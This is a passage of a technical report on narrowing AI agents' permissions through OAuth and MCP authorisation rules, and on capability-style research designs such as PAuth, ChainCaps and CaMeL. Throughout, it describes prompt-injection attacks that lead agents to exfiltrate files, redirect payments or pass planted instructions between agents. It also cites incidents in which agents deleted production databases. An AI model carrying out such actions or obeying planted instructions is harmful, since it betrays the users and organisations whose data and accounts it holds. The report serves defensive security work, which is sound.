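How far a permission should extend beyond the current task depends on how often the agent will need it and what the agent could do with it in the meantime. If Alice has her assistant reply to customers several times a week, it makes sense to let it keep permission to send mail. If she has it permanently delete old messages once a year, approving a prompt takes her a few seconds, while a standing permission puts her mailbox at risk all year. Permission to read a public calendar carries little risk, however often the agent needs it.

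An extra permission can also become more dangerous because of the others an agent already has. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* discusses what the programmer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent that reads Alice's private files and strangers' emails has the first two. If it could also send messages, a malicious email could make it send her files to an attacker. The same permission would be much safer in an agent that reads nothing from strangers.

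The person who chooses a broad grant often isn't the one harmed if it goes wrong. A connector's developer benefits from fewer failed tasks and complaints, but the account's owner loses the data. The harm can also reach others. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, car rental companies that had not chosen the token had customers at the counter with missing bookings. It is reasonable for a user to knowingly accept some risk to their own files for convenience, but an employee who does the same with a company's files is putting someone else's security at risk.

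Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent should be responsible for what it does, since the organisation that switched it on can't pass that responsibility to the vendor. This would at least give the person who wants the convenience a reason to consider the risks. Companies can also make developers bear some of the consequences of broad requests by refusing them, as the Asana customer's organisation did.

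## Narrower grants within OAuth and MCP

An application that uses OAuth can request a subset of a service's scopes, and extensions to the standard let it narrow a token in other ways. The Model Context Protocol has adopted part of this since 2025, and its specification now describes how an agent can start with a small grant and request more when needed. But the protocol has no standard way to express a permission as specific as "pay Bob $100", and support for narrower grants varies widely between applications and servers.

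### How MCP's authorisation rules developed

MCP had no authorisation framework when Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, so developers had to decide for themselves how to protect a server. The March 2025 version added one based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. It also let developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Applications can use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, but the labels don't restrict what the tool can do.

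Three later versions changed the rules again.

| Version | Main changes to authorisation | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A separate authorisation server issues tokens, and clients name the MCP server each token is for | Where a token works |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves by a web address and request scopes gradually | Who gets a token, and how much it allows at first |
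| July 2026 | Clients check which authorisation server a reply came from, and never reuse one server's client credentials with another | Who gets a token |

Under the March 2025 version of MCP, a server might have to log users in and issue tokens as well as run tools. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, notes that the June version moved logins and token issuing to a dedicated authorisation server. The June version also began requiring clients to name the server they want a token for, so that malicious servers couldn't obtain tokens meant for others (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

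Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) introduced a new form of client identity, a web address that leads to a short file describing the client. An attacker can still write "Claude" in the file's name field but can't put a file on Anthropic's website, so Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* tells developers that the consent page must show the host in the address instead of the name.

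Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates the older method, in which clients register themselves automatically. The most common security flaw Zhou and colleagues found was in servers that used this method. Servers can keep using it for at least twelve months, the minimum period the protocol's policy sets between deprecating a feature and removing it.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that the July changes apply long-established OAuth practices and add no fundamentally new concepts. The July rules are still current, and in late November 2026 the draft of the next Model Context Protocol version contained only minor changes.

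Most of these revisions control who gets a token and where it works. They make theft and impersonation harder, but a token that gave full access to Alice's mailbox under the 2025 rules still does under the 2026 rules. Gradual consent to scopes, added in November 2025, is the change that can reduce how much authority an agent holds.

Authorisation also remains optional, so a server that lets anyone call its tools still complies with MCP. New versions of the rules don't update existing servers, and Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

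### Step-up authorisation, message by message

Suppose Alice connects her assistant to an MCP server for her company's files. She asks it to read a report and later to save a corrected copy. Under the July 2026 rules, the exchange should go like this:

1. The client asks to read the file without presenting a token. The server refuses with the web status code 401, which means that the client has to log in. The refusal names the scope needed, files:read.
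2. The client opens the consent page in Alice's browser and requests files:read for this server. She approves, and the client gets a token and reads the report.
3. When Alice asks for the corrected copy, the client calls the saving tool with the same token. The server refuses with the code 403, the error "insufficient_scope" and the name of the missing scope, files:write.
4. The client adds files:write to the scopes it has already requested and sends Alice back to the consent page.
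5. If she approves, the client gets a new token with both scopes and repeats the call. It may try a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

The size of the first grant depends on the server's developer. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that a server name the scope it needs when it first refuses a client's request. If the server doesn't name one, the client requests every scope on the server's public list. Developers are supposed to list only the scopes that basic functions need. If they list everything, the user sees what Anthropic's guide calls "an over-broad consent prompt" before asking for anything.

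The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification justifies the fallback of requesting every available scope on the grounds that the user and the authorisation server can then decide what to allow. That works only if the user can refuse some of the scopes, but ChatGPT, for example, requires people to approve all the Google permissions it requests.

A server's second refusal can also list more scopes than the operation needs. The November 2025 guidance encouraged servers to repeat the scopes a client already had, so that the client wouldn't lose them. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* objects that this mixes up what an operation needs with what the client has done before. In the company's example, a tool for updating an employee's mood needs only employees:write, but the refusal would also name employees:read. The server would have to inspect each client's current token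 to do this, and clients would request more than the operation needed. The July 2026 rules make the client responsible for keeping its earlier scopes, so the server can name just the scopes the current operation requires.

Step-up authorization adds permissions but has no step for the client to give files:write back after saving the report. In Yu and colleagues' workflows, gradual requests halved the unneeded authority that agents held, but only permission expiry removed the rest.

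An old approval can therefore cover a new and much more dangerous action. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The call succeeds because the user approved the admin:write scope three hours earlier and the agent's token includes it. MCP has no standard way for the server to require that a person is still present and agrees, though the host application can ask for confirmation.

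### When nobody is there to approve

Step-up authorization is of little use to an agent that runs unattended overnight. MCP lets a client acting on its own behalf either try to get more scopes or give up immediately. If getting them requires a person's consent, the job stops until someone is there to give it.

Companies can instead let an administrator decide on access. In June 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced a stable MCP extension that lets an organisation manage access to servers through the system its employees use to log in. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were among the first to adopt it. Employees get access to their servers at first login, without a separate consent page for each one.

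Having an administrator approve access for everyone could have prevented a choice like that of the Vercel employee who clicked "Allow All". It could also spread a mistake, because a broad scope the administrator approves applies to every user. In Claude, a refusal that would normally prompt the user to log in instead leads to an automatic exchange of tokens that the user doesn't see, so even a careful employee has no chance to notice that the assistant has asked for too much.

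Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge in *The New MCP Roadmap* that MCP's authorisation still assumes a person will approve access in a browser. They want a standard way for servers to recognise agents that run in the cloud, act for an absent user or pass narrower authority to sub-agents. They also plan to finish MCP's support for a standard that ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the client, so that someone who copies the token can't use it without the key. This would not narrow the access the token grants.

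### What it takes to express "pay Bob $100"

Suppose Alice's bank runs an MCP server that offers a scope called payments:write, and she asks her assistant to pay Bob $100. Step-up authorization can delay her approval until the assistant is about to pay, but the resulting token would still allow payments of any amount to any payee.

Three extensions to OAuth narrow different parts of this.

| Limit on the token | What the token would still allow |
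|---|---|
| The payments:write scope alone | Any payment to anyone, at every service that accepts the token |
| The scope and a resource indicator | Any payment to anyone, through the bank's MCP server |
| The scope, after a token exchange | Any payment to anyone, through the next service in the chain |
| A rich authorization request | A payment of $100 to Bob, possibly more than once |

Resource indicators (RFC 8707) limit where a token works. The client includes the MCP server's address in its token request, and the authorisation server writes it into the token. If a malicious server receives a token from Alice's client and presents it to her bank, the bank can reject it because the token names a different server. MCP requires clients to send the address even to authorisation servers that ignore it, so the protection also depends on the authorisation server recording the address and the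 MCP server checking it.

Token exchange (RFC 8693) is for requests that pass through several services. If the bank's MCP server has to call a separate payments service, it can send the token it received to an authorisation server and get back a new one for that service. The new token can have fewer scopes, and it can record that the MCP server is acting for Alice.

MCP forbids the simpler approach, in which the server passes Alice's token to the service behind it. According to MCP's security guidance, clients could otherwise use their tokens directly with that service, bypassing controls such as limits on the number of requests. The service's logs could also attribute a request to the wrong party, making incidents harder to investigate.

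Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) describe the action itself. Instead of only naming a scope, the client sends a structured description whose fields depend on the service. For this payment, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "bank_payment",
  "payee": "Bob, account 1234",
  "amount": "100.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

The consent page can then show Alice the payee and the amount. If a malicious email causes the model to attempt a $5,000 payment to a stranger, the bank can refuse it because it doesn't match what she approved, whether or not the model detects the attack.

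The bank still has to decide how long the approval lasts and how often the client can use it. If the approval isn't limited to one payment, an agent that repeats a call after a timeout could pay Bob twice. But approving each payment separately would be tedious for someone who pays fifty invoices a day.

MCP's current specification lists resource indicators among its standards, but not the other two extensions. A bank can still use those two with its own software, but a general-purpose client that follows only MCP's rules has no instruction to send a description of the payment.

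MCP allows a partial workaround. A server may choose the scopes for a call based on the call's arguments, and it doesn't have to list them all in advance. The bank could therefore refuse the first attempt to pay Bob and reply that the call requires a made-up scope such as "pay-bob-100-usd". Its authorisation server would have to parse that name and show Alice what it means, and other banks would probably use different names. A structured format avoids having to encode each payment in a scope name.

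Even an exact description of a purchase may not limit what an agent can do with what it buys. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent whose task allows it to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the provider supplies an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. A refund would return the money but might not cancel the credential. Task-bound designs beyond OAuth try to limit the authority an agent gains through a purchase, which checking the payment does not do.

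### Support in clients

Claude and ChatGPT can start without access to a user's account. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude can use a server's public tools without a login, for instance to browse a shop's products. When the user asks about her own orders, Claude shows a "Connect" button and repeats the call after she logs in.

OpenAI's *Authentication* guide describes how developers can specify, for each tool, whether it works without a login and which scopes it requires. For example, a search tool could require only search.read, while a tool that creates documents could require docs.write.

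Both products can ask for more scopes later, but each needs a different signal from the server. For Claude, the server has to reject the HTTP request with a 403. OpenAI's guide instead tells developers to put the authorisation request in the tool's result. If a server sent Claude an ordinary tool error like this, Claude would pass the text to the model and show the user no login prompt. A developer who wants both products to be able to ask for more scopes may therefore have to build the feature twice. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, points out the same mismatch between OpenAI's instructions and the specification.

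Claude also doesn't fully follow the July 2026 rule about keeping earlier scopes. When it requests a new scope, it includes those the server advertised at the start, but not reliably those the user added later. Suppose Alice first approved reading files, then saving them, and now approves deleting them. Her new token may allow reading and deleting but not saving. Her grant would then be accidentally narrower than the specification intends, and she would have to approve saving again. Anthropic tells developers to avoid this by listing every scope the user still needs in the refusal.

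ChatGPT's limits may also lead developers to move away from static credentials. ChatGPT can't present a custom API key to an MCP server or log in as an application acting on its own behalf, so a server that identifies its users only by API key has to add OAuth before ChatGPT can access their private data.

Other clients were slower to support step-up. A bug report on the forum for the code editor Cursor, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), describes its behavior in February 2026. When a tool needed another scope, Cursor showed an error but offered no way to approve the scope, so the user had to log out completely and start again. Cursor may have fixed this since. A user who expects this has a good reason to approve everything the first time.

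A feature missing from a software kit for building clients can affect many applications. *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)* (koic, 2026) added step-up to MCP's official Ruby kit in June 2026, seven months after the specification introduced it. Until then, the kit started a new login only after a 401 response. There is no published count of MCP clients that support step-up.

### Support in servers

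GitHub's MCP server lets users turn on a read-only mode, choose groups of tools, or exclude particular tools. Since December 2025, they can also select individual tools. GitHub (2025) gives the example of combining all the tools for proposed code changes with one tool that edits issues and one that reads files.

These settings don't narrow the token. Even in read-only mode, someone who steals a classic token with the "repo" scope can change code.

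GitHub's remote server supports step-up authorization for OAuth users, but GitHub's broad scopes limit the benefit. According to Glama's *PAT Scope Filtering*, a copy of GitHub's documentation, "repo" includes the scopes for public repositories and security alerts. Once a user has approved "repo" for one tool, tools that need either of those scopes can run without another prompt.

The network and hosting company Cloudflare added step-up authorization to the MCP server for its API on 19 October 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). The feature works only in clients that support step-up.

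Cloudflare has also addressed all-or-nothing consent. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) reports that developers can now decide in advance which scopes their application can work without and mark them as optional, so that users can decline them. Cloudflare gave MCP servers as its main reason, because agents tend to request every scope they might need.

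In a July 2026 article, Microsoft goes further than MCP's procedure, recommending separate roles for reading and writing and that any extra permissions expire automatically when a workflow ends. Companies that build and run agents have to set up the roles and expiry themselves.

A read-only mode isn't always enough. It wouldn't have solved the problem Okta's researchers found in Atlassian's remote server, where an administrator who wanted agents to edit wiki pages but not project tickets needed separate write permissions for the two.

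No published study counts the MCP servers that support step-up, or compares the official servers of Google, Microsoft and Atlassian on read-only modes and scopes for each tool. The closest is a public dataset by Brennenstuhl, in *Agent authorization, on the record*, which checks 39 servers against 23 requirements of the July 2026 rules. By 3 November 2026, it had results for 611 of the 897 combinations (68%). Its automatic scanner reads only the information servers publish about themselves. It can't test step-up, because a server sends the second refusal only to a client that has logged in but lacks a scope.

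Zhou and colleagues' survey gives a rough upper limit on the share of servers that could support MCP's step-up procedure, which requires OAuth. In May 2026, 30% of the live remote servers they found required an OAuth login. The true limit could be somewhat higher, because a server that requires a login only when someone calls a protected tool might look open from outside. Many of the servers with OAuth may not support step-up.

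### What users get by default

A narrow option has little effect if people have to find it and turn it on. On Cloudflare's server, users who want to start with the least access have to choose "Minimal" on the consent page. Users who don't choose it may approve more than their first task requires, even though both the server and the client support step-up.

GitHub's server also allows changes unless the user or the token prevents them. By default, it turns on tools for repositories, issues and proposed code changes, including tools that write. Glama's *Server Configuration Guide*, another copy of GitHub's documentation, lists read-only mode as a separate setting. The server automatically hides tools that a classic token doesn't cover, but this makes little difference to a user who created a broad token.

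Neither company has published how many users choose the narrower setting, so a survey of features can count a server as supporting least privilege even if most of its users hold broad grants. To measure default use, a researcher would have to connect to many servers as an ordinary user, accept the preselected options and record the scopes on the resulting tokens, much as Zhu and colleagues did for nine connectors.

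## Capability-style designs and how far they are adopted

The scope `payments:write` lets an agent pay anyone, whereas a capability could limit it to paying Bob from one account. Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 are designed to give agents this narrower authority, and some older tools do something similar for files, programs and payments.

### Three tests

*LACUNA* (2026) summarises the object-capability model, which has its roots in work from 1966. In this model, code can cause an effect only through capabilities that other code has passed to it. This suggests three tests for any design that claims to use capabilities:

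- The authority travels with a specific reference, which identifies the resource as well as the action.
- Whoever holds the reference can narrow it before passing it on.
- The agent can reach nothing else by default.

An ordinary OAuth token does badly on all three. Its scopes name no particular account or payee, its holder can't narrow it without going back to the authorisation server, and the agent may have other tokens or access to all of Alice's files.

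Developers also use "capability" for ordinary permissions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses "capability gating" to mean deciding which tools an agent can see. It reviews three toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and one from the payments company Stripe. All three limited the tools, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were allowed. In a test with mock payments, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the call was well formed and the agent was allowed to use that tool.

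Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes setting an agent's permissions according to its role and current task. This could reduce excess authority a good deal, but the scheme fails the first test because each of its 15 permissions grants access to a tool rather than to a particular file or account. Noyan has published 600 synthetic office tasks labelled with the permissions they need, but hasn't yet tested whether the system would choose those permissions correctly.

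*AGENTCAP* (2026) comes closer. Its signed tokens name one agent, one action and one resource, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. An agent can delegate to another agent only if the new token meets these conditions:

- same action and same resource
- call budget ≤ the parent's budget
- expiry ≤ the parent's expiry
- remaining delegation depth < the parent's depth

A delegated token can therefore never allow more than its parent did, but it also can't be narrowed to a smaller resource. If Alice's assistant has a token for reading a folder, it can give a sub-agent a token with fewer calls and less time, but not one limited to a single file in the folder. *DelegateGuard* (2026) lets an agent narrow the purpose, the data, the operations and the places the data may go, and revoking a grant also cancels everything derived from it.

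### PAuth: the task as the permission

PAuth, the design in *Beyond OAuth*, derives an agent's authority from the user's own description of the task. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to check the balance of her Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from her Chase account. It works like this:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to both banks.
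2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. It has to use a restricted form of Python that allows calls, conditions and simple arithmetic but no loops.
3. Ordinary software works out from the program which calls the bank should expect, and under what conditions. The paper calls each of these descriptions a slice.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records the call that produced the number.
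5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000, calculates a quarter of it and compares the result with the request.

Chase's slice looks roughly like this:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

If the agent tries to transfer $301, or to pay somebody else, the request doesn't match and Chase asks the user for approval. The agent can't invent a larger balance, because it can't produce Citi's signature. A rich authorization request could also specify a payee and an amount, but somebody would have to know the amount when making the request, and here nobody knows it until Citi replies.

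The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks. Most came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking jobs while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. The researchers also wrote 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a payee, using a different tool or skipping a condition.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Off-task calls stopped |
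|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to include every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The results were the same when the tasks ran on OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, with each group of services on a separate MCP server.

"Stopped" means that the server asked the user for approval, so a careless user could still let a bad call through. PAuth should make this less likely by asking for approval less often. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. A system that asked about every call would have interrupted the user each time, while PAuth never interrupted the user for the rewritten tasks.

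But the rewriting matters a good deal. One original task asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", using details from someone's message. The rewritten version gives her name, her email address and both channels. A user who already knew these details might not have needed the agent to look them up.

The agent can rewrite the task text for the user. If she wants to email the third address in her contacts file, the agent can look up the address, put it into the task text and highlight it for her to confirm. But if an attacker has changed the file, the agent may put the attacker's address into the task. The user's review is then the only protection, and PAuth assumes she does it carefully.

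Step 2 is the only part of the servers' checking that depends on a language model. GPT-4.1 translated all 100 tasks correctly, and three other models made no mistakes on the subsets they were tested on. If the program breaks the grammar, the server has the model retry up to twice, and authorises nothing if the retries also fail. The paper argues that other mistakes will usually block a legitimate call rather than allow an attacker's, which would have to match the faulty rule by chance. This is convincing for a random payee or amount, but less so if the agent's model and the bank's model misinterpret an ambiguous request in the same way, since the agent's wrong call would then match the bank's wrong rule.

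PAuth also reduces privacy, because every participating service gets the full text of the task. If the same instruction included a request to email the user's accountant, Chase would see it. Translation costs only $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, but each server has to pay for its own.

### ChainCaps: authority that shrinks with each step

PAuth checks individual calls against a task, whereas *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows the data from one call to the next. The paper gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but the email it sends out contains confidential salaries.

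ChainCaps gives every piece of data a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. The salaries might have permission to appear on the user's screen but not to leave by email or web request, while the industry figures may do all three. When a tool *t* combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output *y*, the budget of the output is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the largest set of permissions that the tool's description allows for its output. The symbol ∩ means that only permissions found in every set remain, so the summary may appear on the screen but the agent can't email it. The agent can't restore permission to send the summary out by using more tools. The exception is a single-use signed token that lifts the restriction for a particular transfer.

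A proxy between the agent and its MCP servers applies these rules, so neither the model nor the servers have to change. Because the proxy can't tell which parts of the model's context influenced its output, it applies the combined restrictions of everything in the context to everything the model produces. This is safe but can be overcautious. The proxy wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult legitimate tasks, or 20% when the researchers cleared the accumulated restrictions between tasks.

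The main test had 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, with three runs of each.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with it | Legitimate tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

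Many of the remaining attacks used routes that the proxy can't monitor. For example, an agent can write a script that sends the data when somebody runs it later.

The results also depend on manifests, which describe where each tool gets data and where it can send it. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed every legitimate task when experts wrote the manifests. It blocked 90.9% of attacks with manifests written from a checklist. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% and also stopped half of the legitimate work. These percentages correspond to 10 and 3 attacks out of 11, so the test may have been small, but the difference is large enough to be a concern if busy developers are expected to write the manifests.

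ChainCaps passes the second test more clearly than the other two. Its budgets limit where data may go, but the agent can use a particular mailbox or account without having a reference to it. The credentials behind the tools keep all their permissions, so someone who steals a credential can bypass the proxy.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

A team at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL, the best-studied of these designs, in 2025. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a program that carries out the task, but it never sees the emails or web pages involved. A second model, which has no tools, reads those and returns values such as a date or a summary.

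An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

In Alice's case, the planning model would write a program that lists her messages, has the other model extract the events and adds them to her calendar. The film-night email couldn't cause a deletion because the program contains no delete step. It could still supply a false date, because the program takes the dates from her messages. The policies are meant to limit how a legitimate plan can use false or sensitive data.

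By the three tests, CaMeL's labels are closer to ChainCaps's budgets than to capabilities in the older sense. The labels travel with data and restrict its use, but they don't give the agent a narrow reference to a mailbox. But the program limits which tools the agent can call during a task, which partly meets the third test.

Later researchers have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) used all four of the benchmark's original task groups. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only the banking tasks but compared CaMeL with and without its policies.

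| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody was attacking |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups, in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Banking, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| Banking, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| Banking, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) |
| Banking, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) |

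Even without policies, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks by keeping the planning model away from untrusted text. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking test, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for that task. Turning the policies on stopped the remaining attacks but almost halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. A bank might still want the policies, since one successful theft can lose it more money than many failed tasks.

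These completion rates are rough. Garby and colleagues ran the banking test's 16 tasks only three times each, and the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends about 27 points either way. Both teams were also comparing CaMeL with their own systems. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a much higher completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, from an early version of the work.

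Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's data tracking. It marks a variable as secret if a secret condition makes the program change it, but not if the condition makes the program leave it alone. An unchanged variable can therefore reveal that a bank balance is above some threshold. The tracking doesn't cover the loop that retries after a failure either, so an attacker who can cause many retries could learn a secret one bit at a time from whether each attempt was blocked.

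Their own system, Randori, tracks data inside a small programming language with machine-checked proofs of its security properties. With its checks on, it completed 65–75% of the banking tasks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. It achieves this completion rate partly by letting the plan mark certain data as trusted in advance, such as the payment details in a file the user mentioned. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without such markings, these attacks fail, but the agent also can't pay bills from files that nobody has tampered with.

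### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates to another, even if both use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, then told a third agent to send Julie a summary on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data and kept to their original plans, but the summary containing it went into the coordinator's message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The third agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

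Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two suggests the benchmark contains few attacks of this kind. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

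### Capabilities inside a programming language

TACIT, which Odersky, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), comes closest to passing all three tests. The agent writes short programs in Scala, a programming language, instead of calling tools directly. To write to a file, its program must hold a capability, an object that represents the file or its folder. A program that holds a folder's capability can get the capability for one file from it and pass on only that. Before the program runs, the compiler checks that it uses no capabilities other than those it holds.

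The compiler can also let a program work with data it is not allowed to reveal. In one example, an agent summarises the differences between confidential contracts. The contracts come in a sealed container, and the agent can apply a function to them only if that function has no access to files, the network or anything else outside. The agent can therefore compare and summarise the contracts but cannot send them anywhere, and the result also stays in a container.

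A malicious contract could still make the summary wrong. The guarantee also depends on the compiler, the library of permitted operations and the person who decides which folders and files the agent gets.

Odersky and colleagues report that agents could write these programs with no significant loss in performance. Garby and colleagues report that TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attack trials on AgentDojo. In the exception, an agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic check counted this as a successful attack.

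### Relatives in existing products

Some of these ideas are much older than AI agents. Odersky and colleagues mention Google's Fuchsia operating system and the CHERI processor design as systems built on capabilities. An agent that works mostly through web services and ordinary laptops gets little benefit from either.

Macaroons, which researchers introduced in 2014, bring the second test to web services. A macaroon is a token to which its holder can add conditions, such as a maximum payment of $100, without contacting the issuer. Cryptography prevents the next holder from removing those conditions. Biscuit is a later token format that works similarly but uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. If Alice's bank accepted either format, her assistant could take a token for paying bills, limit it to Bob and $100, and give the limited version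 to a sub-agent. *Beyond OAuth* objects that such conditions have to be fixed values, so they can't express a limit such as a quarter of a balance that nobody has looked up yet.

WebAssembly, a format for running programs in isolation, passes the third test. A WebAssembly program can't access files or the network unless the software running it provides a function for doing so. But this restriction helps only if developers package their tools for WebAssembly.

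A sandbox can confine ordinary programs too, and some coding agents can run their commands in one. Sandboxes usually set one boundary for a whole session, which may be wide. Odersky and colleagues note that people often give coding agents a whole project directory, which may contain keys and passwords. If the PocketOS token had been in the project the agent was working on, a sandbox around that project's directory would have been little help.

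File pickers are probably the most familiar capability-style design. When a user selects a document in a picker, that choice both identifies the file and gives the app permission to open it. Google's per-file Drive permission works this way. *Beyond OAuth* traces the idea to research on "access control gadgets", trusted buttons and drop zones that treat a user's action as permission for that action alone.

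Payment mandates apply the same principle to purchases. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a statement of what an agent may buy, and the companies handling the payment can check it. This gives much the same protection as a rich authorization request.

Redpanda, a data company, uses a related design in its products, according to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026). The owner of a data source limits what any agent may do with it, and whoever builds an agent can tighten those limits but not loosen them. A proxy enforces both sets of limits and can also remove records or fields before the agent sees them. The study tested a simplified version on imitations of the workplace services Jira and ServiceNow. In the main comparison, protected data leaked to the agent or a forbidden change went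 through in 57.6% of runs without the proxy and 0.2% with it. Agents fulfilled the request in 79.1% of runs without the proxy and 60.9% with it. Some of that drop was desirable, because agents without the proxy had sometimes fulfilled the request by using data they shouldn't have seen.

The table applies the three tests to these designs. A "research prototype" is a design that only its researchers are known to have used. An "option" is something developers or users have to choose.

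| Design | Specific reference? | Can the holder narrow it? | Nothing else by default? | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | Mostly, through the signed task and values | No | Yes, unless the user approves more | Research prototype |
| ChainCaps | No, it limits data | Yes, automatically | Only for calls through its proxy | Research prototype with public code |
| CaMeL | No, it labels data | Partly, through the labels | Partly, through the plan | Research prototype with public code |
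| TACIT | Yes | Yes | Yes, for programs it runs | Research prototype with public code |
| Redpanda's proxy | No, the agent's identity decides | No, but its builder can | Yes, for calls through the proxy | In use at the company |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | If the issuer names a resource | Yes | Depends on the agent's other credentials | Option for services |
| WebAssembly | Depends on the functions supplied | Depends on the functions supplied | Yes | Default within WebAssembly, but an option for tools |
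| Sandboxes for local tools | No | No | Partly, depending on the boundary | Option under MCP's guidance; products differ |
| Google's per-file Drive access | Yes | No | Yes, for Drive files | Option for developers |
| Signed payment mandates | Yes, for a purchase | Depends on the mandate | Only for payments | Option for payment companies and shops |

Developers don't always choose the narrower option. ChatGPT and Asana, for example, request full Drive access. Several of the research designs have public, working code, but downloads don't show whether anyone has given it access to a real mailbox.

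### Services have to check the new tokens

A narrow token works only if the service that receives it checks the limits. With PAuth, both banks in the example would have to run a language model, create slices, sign their replies and recognise each other's signatures. A user can't make her bank do any of this, and the bank gets little benefit until other services do the same.

*Beyond OAuth* suggests that an organisation could instead run a trusted proxy that does the checking and then calls the service with an ordinary OAuth token. *CapSeal* (2026) takes a similar approach to secret keys. The agent asks a separate program to perform an operation, and that program uses the key without showing it to the agent. A coding agent under this system couldn't find a Railway token and paste it into a command.

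Limiting the agent through a proxy is much easier to adopt because the service doesn't have to change. But the proxy still holds a credential with broad authority, and an intruder who stole that credential, as probably happened at Context.ai, could ignore the limits on the agent.

### Somebody has to set the limits

Most of these systems need a person to decide how each tool, file or piece of data may be used. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL has a separate policy function for every tool, which could mean hundreds of functions in a large company, with duplicated or inconsistent rules. ChainCaps needs its manifests, and TACIT needs somebody to choose the agent's files and write the library that controls them. Developers who now request broad scopes to save time may not do this work carefully.

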